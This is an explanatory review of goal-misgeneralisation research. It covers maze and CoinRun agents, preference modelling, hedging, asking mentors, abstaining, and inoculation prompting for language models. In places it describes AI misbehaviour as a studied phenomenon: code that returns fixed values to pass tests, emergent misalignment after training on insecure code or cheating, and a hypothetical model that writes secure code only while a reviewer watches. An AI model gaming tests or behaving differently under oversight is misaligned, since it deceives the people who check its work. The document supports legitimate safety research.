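During training, the agent never encountered a guide that was wrong. When Shah and colleagues supplied one, the agent kept following it despite the penalties. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect the problem, but it had not learned in training to treat a penalty as evidence about its guide.

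With the misleading guide, the agent could still perceive and navigate as before, but following the guide took it to the wrong places. Flipping the agent's view changed the input that all its behavior depended on, so it lost its competence as well.

### What more varied training changed

Both teams tested whether more variety in training would prevent these failures:

| Experiment | Change to training | Result |
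|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | The coin is in a random place in 2% of levels | Agents miss the coin much less often, and more variety helps further |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | The coin is anywhere in the last fifth of the level | Agents collect coins anywhere in the level |
| Cheese in a maze | The cheese is anywhere in a region around the corner, which the researchers gradually enlarge | Agents find the cheese more often, but rely on its usual location until the region is quite large |
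| Monsters and shields | Episodes last 100 steps instead of 25 | Agents behave almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps |

A small amount of the right variation in the object's position during training can be enough to teach an agent to seek the object, but some kinds of variation work slowly, as in the cheese maze. When the cheese is within a few squares of the corner, heading for the corner is still a good way to start, so training only weakly discourages it. Placing the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level discourages running to the end more directly, because an agent that runs past the coin may miss the reward.

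In each case, the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had already chosen or seen the failure. Shah and colleagues point out that developers have to anticipate the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. They mention a possible remedy for the sphere-visiting agent, training it with a wider range of partners, but don't test it. Methods that fix the CoinRun failure with less advance knowledge require the agent to keep track of several possible goals.

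### Taking the object away

The CoinRun trial that came closest to removing the coin entirely used an invisible one. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the end of the level, as before, then tested them with the coin elsewhere, first visible and then invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They apparently hit it by accident on their way to the end.

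These agents' behaviour did not depend on the coin, and they still appeared purposeful in levels without a visible one. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignores it completely would, so the coin may have kept a weak influence. The results may differ because the two teams used different training algorithms and only one team's network had a memory.

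In another trial, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes where that line was replaced by a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. Otherwise, leaving out runs where the red line blocked the way, it went to the gem, which had the same colour as the original goal, in 89% of 102 runs.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues removed the cheese signal inside a network. Langosco and colleagues had trained this network with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A project member who posts as monte m measured this in 10,000 random mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.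 The agent always found cheese inside the 5 × 5 region, and its success elsewhere depended on how far the cheese was from that region.

Turner's team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in its activations the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector at every step in a maze with cheese, the agent ignored the cheese. Turner also found a vector that drew the agent towards the top right corner when he added it, and the two vectors could both take effect at once. The network therefore seems to have represented the two destinations separately enough for researchers to change one without destroying the other.

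Subtracting the cheese vector leaves the cheese in the image the network receives, so it differs from deleting the cheese. But the two should have similar effects if the vector captures most of the cheese's effect on the network. In that case, the best guess is that the agent would go to the corner in a maze without cheese, as it already does in many mazes where it ignores the cheese. We could not make this prediction for an agent whose only destination was the cheese. A later student project, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests that the failure may come from a few channels in the network that respond unreliably in unfamiliar mazes.

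### Testing agents on unfamiliar pairs

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically replaced the goal object. Their agents see an 8 × 8 maze as an image and move one square at a time. Each basic training maze has one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it gives a reward of 1, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps. The 12 possible goals are crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, each in black, red or blue.

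They first trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each of these 12 agents eight times and trained the copies for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black goal. They used the resulting 108 agents to study how training affects preferences. They later trained further agents in mazes that also contained a worthless second object, for a total of 298.

For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. A red cross appears in 23 of the pairs, so an agent trained only on red crosses has no goal object in the other 253. For an agent trained on two different goals, 231 pairs contain neither goal.

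Nothing in training determined what the agents should do with two unfamiliar objects, and they could have behaved erratically. Brown and Young tested whether one number per object could summarise an agent's choices. They used Elo scores, which chess players use to rate each other. If V_A and V_B are the scores of two objects, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(-(V_A - V_B)/400)).

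These scores require an agent's choices between different pairs of options to be consistent. If an agent chooses A over B and B over C in 75% of cases each, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. The predicted odds for A over C are then 9 to 1, so the agent should choose A in 90% of cases.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. This figure covers nearly 300 agents, including those trained with a second object. It is strong evidence that the agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never encountered in training.

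Consistency doesn't imply that the agents pursued these objects often, because the test compares the objects only in episodes where the agent reached at least one of them. An agent that reached A in 8 of 100 episodes and B in 2 would show the same relative preference as one that reached A in 80 and B in 20.

### Which features mattered

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

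Agents also kept valuing features of earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, and valued crosses as well. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents by comparing training histories that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents whose first goal had that feature valued it much more at the end, even though their second goal didn't have it.

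If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agent value that feature more and taught it less about the new feature. An agent trained on one red object and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

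The agents typically didn't pursue most objects. Brown and Young report this with Elo scores rather than as a share of episodes. They set the score for reaching neither object to zero, and the objects' average score was negative. The average rose when training included more distinct features, so agents with more varied training histories pursued more objects.

As an example of negative scores, suppose an agent gives two objects a score of -100 each. Each object then has a weight of 10^(-100/400), or about 0.56, and reaching neither has a weight of 1, so the agent would reach neither in 1/2.12, or about 47%, of episodes. In those episodes, the agent could have been stuck, wandering, or still looking for its old goal. Which of these happened can't be determined from the scores, but it matters a great deal for predicting what an agent does when its goal object is absent.

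### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the others are 0.
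2. Give the simulated agent a list w of ten hidden numbers, all equal to w₀ at the start.
3. Calculate each object's value as v = φ · Sw. The table S contains 55 adjustable numbers, which control how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how training on one feature affects others.
4. Convert the values into probabilities. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither.
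5. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 steps, each in the direction that most increases J = p + τ × h(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(p) = -p log p - (1 - p) log(1 - p) is largest when p is one half. This second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect.
6. If there is a second stage, start it with the values of w from the end of the first.
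7. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the mismatch.

The last step fits 57 numbers in total, and every agent shares them. Only the training history differs from one prediction to another.

When the training maze contains only the goal, its value approaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value approaches 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal in about 81% of episodes. Training on a goal g also changes the value of every other object, by

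(1/τ - v_g) × (φ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g),

where v_g is the goal's value before the stage, φ describes the other object and Sᵀ is the table S with its rows and columns exchanged. The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The fraction measures how similar the two objects are to the network. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, training on red crosses has these effects:

| Object | Value before training | Value after training |
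|---|---|---|
| Red cross | -1.38 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | -1.19 | 0.57 |
| Red ring | -2.03 | -1.34 |
| Blue plus | -1.65 | -1.88 |
| Blue ring | -1.84 | -2.20 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, these values give a 58% chance of reaching the cross, 9% for the ring and 33% for neither. If the maze contains a blue plus and a blue ring, neither of which shares a feature with the training goal, the chance of reaching neither rises to 79%. These percentages are predictions of the fitted model, so they only roughly indicate how often the real agents reached neither object.

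The formula also shows why old goals persist. If the simulated agent trains on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, the value of a blue diamond falls only from 1.43 to 1.17 during the second stage. An agent that trains only on red crosses values a blue diamond at -1.80. The second stage contains no blue diamonds, so the agent loses nothing by continuing to value them. Their value changes slightly, but only because the two objects are somewhat opposed in the fitted table.

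A shared feature has the opposite effect and reduces new learning. After training on red diamonds, the simulated agent already gives red crosses a value of about -0.04 because they are red. That value has to rise by only 1.47 to reach 1.43, compared with 2.82 for a new agent, so training changes the hidden numbers about half as much. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking", in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

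### How accurate the predictions were

Brown and Young measured error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare an agent's old and new models. Lower numbers are better. In the first test below, they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. In the second, they fitted the method to agents with one training stage and predicted the preferences of agents with two.

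| Method | Held-out histories | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second test is more impressive because the method predicted two-stage agents much better than chance, even though it had no examples of an agent changing goals. The version that used only the last stage did considerably worse in both tests, which confirms that earlier training continued to matter. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference on held-out histories. Order does have an effect when goals share a feature, but it explains only a small part of the variation between agents.

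When fitted to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only the runs that reached an object. The lower figure is the better measure of how well the method predicts a choice between two objects, since it doesn't depend on how often the agent reaches any object.

Some error is unavoidable for a method of this kind. When Brown and Young fitted a separate score for every object to each agent's observed choices, the error was still 0.092. Their method, latent policy gradients, had an error of 0.151 on the same data, and random guessing had an error of 0.368. Their method therefore achieved about 79% of the improvement over random guessing that was possible with such scores.

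Brown and Young had observed many similar agents generalise and used that experience to predict how new ones would, so their success doesn't contradict the limits on prediction from behaviour alone.

### From small mazes to larger systems

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. They suggest that researchers could estimate its frequency by varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many of them change an agent's goal.

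Specific preferences may not carry over even between small networks. Brown and Young connect the importance of shape to known tendencies of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent favoured colour over shape, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. The two experiments used different network designs, images and amounts of training, and any of these could have reversed the preference, so a developer couldn't safely assume which feature would matter more in a third network.

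Brown and Young tested only one network design and one training algorithm, with at most two stages and one random starting point for each agent. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This works well for coloured shapes, but an agent might value red crosses without valuing either red objects or crosses. They knew all the relevant features because they had drawn the objects. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, whose training may involve many goals that overlap in unknown ways.

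Larger models also train in several stages, which is why Brown and Young studied sequences of goals. In their simulation, a later stage doesn't correct a preference for something it never includes, and this mechanism is simple enough that it could operate elsewhere. But the later stages of a language model's training cover far more situations than a maze with one object, so they have more opportunities to change old preferences. The maze results give a reason to look for persistent goals in such models, but they don't show how strong those goals would be.

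Size alone doesn't ensure that a model will notice when its goal variable is missing. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown variables. The computer asks for the value of each variable and then gives the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" After the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer of 8.

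Gopher could do the arithmetic and had instructions to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables. But it had learned from the examples in its prompt to ask at least one question first, and it still did so when there was nothing to ask about. Gopher learned this without receiving any reward, so the same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. The example also shows that a model can ask a question without having noticed a gap in what it knows.

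## Agents designed to notice the change and hedge, ask or stop

When a variable really is missing, unlike in Gopher's case, designers can build an agent to hedge between the goals that fit its training, ask somebody which goal they meant, or stop. In experiments, agents have often noticed the change late or not at all.

### A blue door and a red window

Armstrong explained hedging with a variant of the red-door maze. An agent learns to reach a door in training mazes where every door is red and nothing else is, and each episode ends when it gets there. It is then put in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training fits at least three goals: reaching a red door, reaching any door, and reaching anything red. The new maze has no red door, so the first goal gives every action the same value and doesn't affect the choice. The agent should therefore visit both the door and the window.

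Their order depends on the layout and on how likely each goal is. Suppose the agent gives "any door" a probability of 0.3, "anything red" 0.2 and "a red door" 0.5. The window is 4 steps away, the door is 10 steps away, and they are 8 steps apart. The reward starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 with each step.

| Plan | Steps to the door | Steps to the window | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door only | 10 | never | 0.240 |
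| Door, then window | 10 | 18 | 0.368 |
| Window, then door | 12 | 4 | 0.412 |

The agent goes to the window first, although the door is more likely to be what its builders wanted.

Armstrong's agent would also give up some reward to ask which goal is right. In this maze, knowing the answer would raise its expected reward only from 0.412 to 0.424, because it can visit both objects. If the episode ended when the agent reached an object, it would have to choose one, and knowing the answer would raise its expected reward from 0.240 to 0.424. Hedging can therefore replace asking only if the agent can satisfy several goals.

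Because the training episodes ended at the door, the agent also can't tell whether it earns reward for arriving or for every turn it spends there. Once it has visited both objects, only the second possibility affects what it should do next. If each turn is worth the same and the door is the likelier goal, the agent should stay beside the door forever. With diminishing returns, it should divide its time between the objects. For example, if its utility is the logarithm of the number of turns at the correct object, and the odds favour the door by 3 to 2, it should spend 60 of every 100 turns at the door.

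This kind of compromise fails when two candidate goals are opposites. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, host Daniel Filan gave the example of a person who seems to want a high bank balance. Their past behaviour would look the same if they wanted a high balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reached a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Once it reaches that length, no balance satisfies both goals. Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore a reversal for which it has no evidence, but he called this way of combining goals "more a placeholder than a full method".

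Such a reversal is possible in the maze too. The training mazes contained no red things other than doors, so the goal "reach doors, and keep away from red things that aren't doors" fits the training data as well as "reach anything red" does. If the agent considered the first goal more likely, it would avoid the window. Its choice therefore depends on how plausible its designers or learning algorithm made each goal before training.

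### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested hedging on the game in which agents run past a coin that is no longer at the end of the level. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm that looks for several ways to extend a reward to new situations:

1. Train an agent as usual on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward, and save the images from the first 50 time steps.
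3. Compare these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produce two candidate reward functions. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
4. Either average the two functions, which gives a "prudent" agent, or show a person a typical high-scoring image for each and let the person choose.
5. Train the agent further in the new levels on the resulting reward.

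They then measured how often each agent got the coin in levels where its position was random:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with a human choice of reward | 71.70% |

The coin often lies on the way to the right, so even the random agent got it in more than half of the levels. The ordinary agent's small advantage over the random agent may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. The prudent agent did better although nobody had told it which reward was correct, and one choice by a person improved the result further. That agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not report a score for an agent trained on the real reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to the game's difficulty.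 Other researchers can't easily check the result because the algorithm is proprietary.

ACE found two candidates because the new levels separated the coin from the end of the level. In the interview, Armstrong illustrated this with pictures showing the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a classifier could rely on any curve of either digit. New pictures with a zero above a one make it useful to separate the top digit from the bottom one. Pictures that mixed the left and right halves of digits would suggest a different split. An agent built this way therefore has to see examples of the change before it can list the relevant goals.

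Hedging would help much less if the coin were missing altogether. The reward for reaching the coin would be zero whatever the agent did, so that reward would drop out of the average, as the red door did. The prudent agent would run to the right-hand end, like the ordinary agent.

### When something new appears

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied the reverse of a missing goal variable, in which a feature absent from training appears at deployment. In their example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. She forgets about lava, so a robot that optimizes her reward function as written may drive through lava to reach the target.

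In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the reward she really intends and w̃ is the one she writes down, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the average w-reward in training of a robot that optimises w̃),

where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to w. The training environment has no lava, so what Alice wrote tells the robot nothing about her opinion of lava. Every value that was plausible before remains equally plausible.

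Suppose that a robot receives a reward of -0.1 for each cell of dirt it crosses, and that a cell of lava might give -1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The direct route to the target crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses seven cells of dirt. A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the lava's average reward of 0, so its uncertainty makes no difference and it takes the direct route, for an expected total of -0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst plausible reward. The direct route then totals -1.3 and the detour -0.7, so the robot takes the detour.

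In simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. When it had only raw observations with 50 features and no indicator for lava, it still did better than a robot that took its objective literally. The problem became much harder when a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets processed the observations first, since it could mistake lava for a target.

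They also tested a case in which two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but at deployment one sensor classified some cells as targets and the other classified them as grass. The literal robot went to those cells because Alice's reward relied on the sensor that detected a target. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors classified as a target. An agent can do this only if some option satisfies both candidate objectives. When the delivery robot's lamp is red and the order comes from the blue depot, no delivery satisfies both.

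A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the worst case depends on what counts as zero. If the designers make the starting position worth zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other forms of caution, such as choosing actions whose reward varies little between candidates.

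None of these methods helps if the right goal is missing from the list of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. They note that if the robot recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants. Asking a human to choose between two images in CoinRun would fail in the same way if both images showed the wrong goal.

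Designers can instead try to teach the right goal before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent heads for the corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Training on average reward that stops within ε of the optimum can leave a wrong goal in place if the levels that expose it make up a share of ε or less. Adversarial training that comes within ε of its own optimum guarantees an agent within ε of the best reward in any mixture of the available levels. Practical versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

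The adversary can only pick levels that the designers can create, and the reward has to be correct in those levels. If the delivery robot's simulator can't simulate crossed wires in the lamp, this training can't prepare the robot for them. For cases where no available level separates the goals, the paper refers to research on agents that ask for help.

### Asking a mentor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent could ask for help from a mentor, another network trained with the coin in random places. When it asked, the mentor chose the agent's action for one time step. They compared methods over 1,000 levels, with the agent asking for help on the same percentage of steps under each method.

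In some methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure what to do, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. Others used Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations into a small sphere and flags any that land far from its centre. Trinh and colleagues gave it either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of the image.

The agent collected more coins with every method than it did alone, even when it asked rarely. But asking at random moments clearly beat the methods based on the agent's uncertainty, and did about as well as those based on unusual observations. With the uncertainty-based methods, the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent can be nearly certain of its next action, for example giving "move right" a probability of 0.97,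 even when its goal is wrong.

To find out how well a method could do, the researchers trained policies in the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the mentor should act. A policy that saw the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. A policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Both policies did better than the mentor alone, but training them requires advance access to the deployment environment and the mentor, which designers don't have in practice.

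Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their critic. An agent that has never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level has no internal signal that the two have separated. The conclusion may not apply to every agent, since the maze network that Turner's team studied, which was trained with the cheese in several positions, did represent the cheese.

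Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. An agent could hand over control and take it back, and was penalized for every step under the expert's control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Methods based on the agent's confidence in its actions beat Deep SVDD, which watches for unusual observations, in 10 of the 19 environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in the earlier study did not hold generally. The researchers also trained policies with access to the test conditions, and giving these policies the raw observations helped in 15 environments.

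These results are less informative about goals than the earlier study. Many of the changes in the benchmark, such as larger mazes, harder levels and new block colours, mainly test whether an agent can still do its task and do not necessarily separate the intended goal from a proxy. An agent may become uncertain when it struggles in a larger maze, but it can remain confident while following a wrong goal.

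Theoretical work gives stronger guarantees under stronger assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can make both its average loss and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

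Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, combine pessimism with deferring to a mentor. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as -L is possible. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent expects 0.9 per step from what it already does. A new plan would earn -1,000 per step forever with probability p, and 1 per step otherwise. Its expected reward is 1 - 1,001p per step, so the agent tries it only if p is below about 0.0001. If every available plan has at least a 0.2% chance of the disaster, the best predicted value falls below -1, and the mentor takes over.

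Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. They also prove that the agent's own planning won't cause an event that a short program could recognise unless a mentor has already caused a similar one. The proofs cover an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and they assume that the true environment is among the ones the agent considers. The agent also receives a reward at every step, which a deployed robot might not.

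These methods all rely on the mentor knowing the right action. If the coin has moved, a mentor can see where it is and go there, but if the delivery robot arrives in a building without depots, someone first has to decide where the parcels should go.

### Stopping when the input looks strange

A commenter on *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposed shutting an agent down whenever its input differs too much from its training data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, can measure the difference. It learns to compress the training inputs well, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, a simpler controller safely stops the machine.

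The participant imagined a factory robot that drops a part and opens the emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. The daylight, sky and buildings outside are unlike anything in its factory training, so the autoencoder can't reconstruct them and the robot stops.

Another participant replied that an input can be new and still compress well. Suppose the factory installs a machine with its own AI, and the robot has never worked with another AI. The machine may look ordinary enough for the autoencoder to reconstruct it, even though the robot doesn't know how to behave around it. The network might also compress the input to a code that means something different from what people would expect. Small, deliberate changes to images can already mislead neural networks in this way, so even training data that covered every possible code would not rule out a mistake.

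The first participant then suggested that the robot also predict its next observations and stop if its total prediction error is unusually large. With human approval, the designers could add the surprising examples to its training data.

Such checks would probably stop the delivery robot in a building without depots, which would look strange enough to trigger them. They might miss a dark lamp, because the lamp fills only a small part of the image. Trinh and colleagues similarly suggest that the coin was hard to detect in raw images because it was small.

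If the switch jams on red, every image is still familiar, so a check for unfamiliar images would miss the change. Summing the prediction errors may not help either. Suppose the two depots order equally often, and the robot measures its error as -log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the colour it saw. The error is then 1 on every run, before and after the jam. A check on the frequency of each colour would work better, since the probability of ten red lamps in a row is only about one in a thousand when the switch works. But if an electrician connects the lamp to the goods lift, and the lift is busy about half the time, the images and the frequencies can both stay the same. The robot could then detect the change only from other information, such as complaints from the depots.

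Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, use a formal model to examine when stopping works. In each round, an agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows a policy that it learned earlier. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy does well on a typical training input, and that its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that input. If the reward at the typical input is 0.8 and L is 0.2, the policy can't lose anything within a distance of 4. Further away it might, and an agent that abstains doesn't learn whether it would have.

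Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the input, can have an infinite expected loss if inputs very far from training are common enough. They also prove that if every input is far from training, the agent can't safely find out whether its policy works, and the best it can do is abstain forever. Their algorithm instead acts within a trusted region unless its experience there already shows harm. When the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best choices approaches zero. The guarantee becomes weak when the inputs have many dimensions, as camera images do.

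The model also requires a safe way to abstain. A delivery robot can usually wait in its loading bay, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane. The model also requires similar inputs to lead to similar rewards. This fails when someone crosses the wires of the delivery robot's lamp. The robot sees exactly the images it saw in training, so its distance from training is zero and it has no reason to abstain. It takes every parcel to the wrong depot.

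## Language models trained with an instruction that is later removed

A language model's closest equivalent to the delivery robot's lamp is a sentence in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Developers often put standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message. If they train a model with one system prompt and use it with another, its behaviour may depend on an instruction that is no longer there. Some researchers now create this mismatch on purpose to keep a model from learning the worst parts of its training data.

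### Conditional traits and conditional objectives

A model might answer in Spanish when its system prompt tells it to, and in English otherwise. Speaking Spanish is then a conditional trait, and the prompt is the variable it depends on. Conditional traits are easy to measure, because researchers can ask the same questions with and without the instruction and count the Spanish answers.

A model has a conditional objective only if it chooses its answers for their results and the prompt determines which results it prefers. For example, a model whose objective was to get unsafe software into use might write insecure code but switch to secure code while a reviewer was checking its work. A model that merely had the trait of writing insecure code would write it for the reviewer too.

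Most experiments in this area record one answer per question, and these answers rarely distinguish a trait from an objective. The CoinRun agents gave better evidence of a goal, because they had to get past different obstacles in each level to reach the end. A model that switches to Spanish on request could be more like a robot that turns left by reflex whenever the lamp is red.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

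Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, described a way to use conditional traits in training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea independently. The method has five steps:

1. Start with training examples that show a trait the developers want together with one they don't want.
2. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.
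3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, and leave the answers unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples, which means training it further in the usual way.
5. Remove the instruction before using the model.

If every training example includes the instruction, the training is ambiguous, like the delivery robot's. The rules "answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" fit the examples equally well. The method works only if the model learns something close to the second rule.

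In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned both traits and kept them in ordinary conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed. It still often used capitals, though less often than when it was trained without the instruction. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

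They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, and measured how often it showed only one of the two traits:

| Instruction during training | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait requested | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| Speak Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
| Use capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
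| Neither trait requested | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without a request for either trait scored low in both columns because it had learned the two traits together. The model trained with the Spanish instruction gave English answers in capitals more than twice as often when the test prompt included "Be concise", although that phrase is unrelated to language or capitals.

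Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour gives harmful or hostile answers on other subjects. They trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model more misaligned, as measured by another model's grading of its answers to eight open questions, each asked 100 times. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt gave far fewer misaligned answers once the prompt was removed than models trained without it.

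Those models still wrote insecure code or expressed odd tastes without the instruction. Training with an instruction that asked for malice mostly suppressed malice. A placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help.

Wichers and colleagues tested four other combinations of wanted and unwanted traits:

| Model | Training data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
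|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Code that passes the visible test by returning a fixed value | Write code that works only on the given test | More correct solutions and less cheating than after ordinary training |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews, with high scores whenever the review mentions ambiance | Reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern |
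| Gemma 2B Instruct | Maths conversations in which the user is always right | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | The model agreed with wrong answers less often |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply | Less abuse, and slightly more persuasive replies |

In the coding test, models trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems than before training, even though every training example contained a cheating solution. The models could still use those examples to learn Python syntax and how to follow requests.

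Small changes in the instruction's wording affected how well it worked. In the maths test, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, "You are malicious" almost eliminated misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

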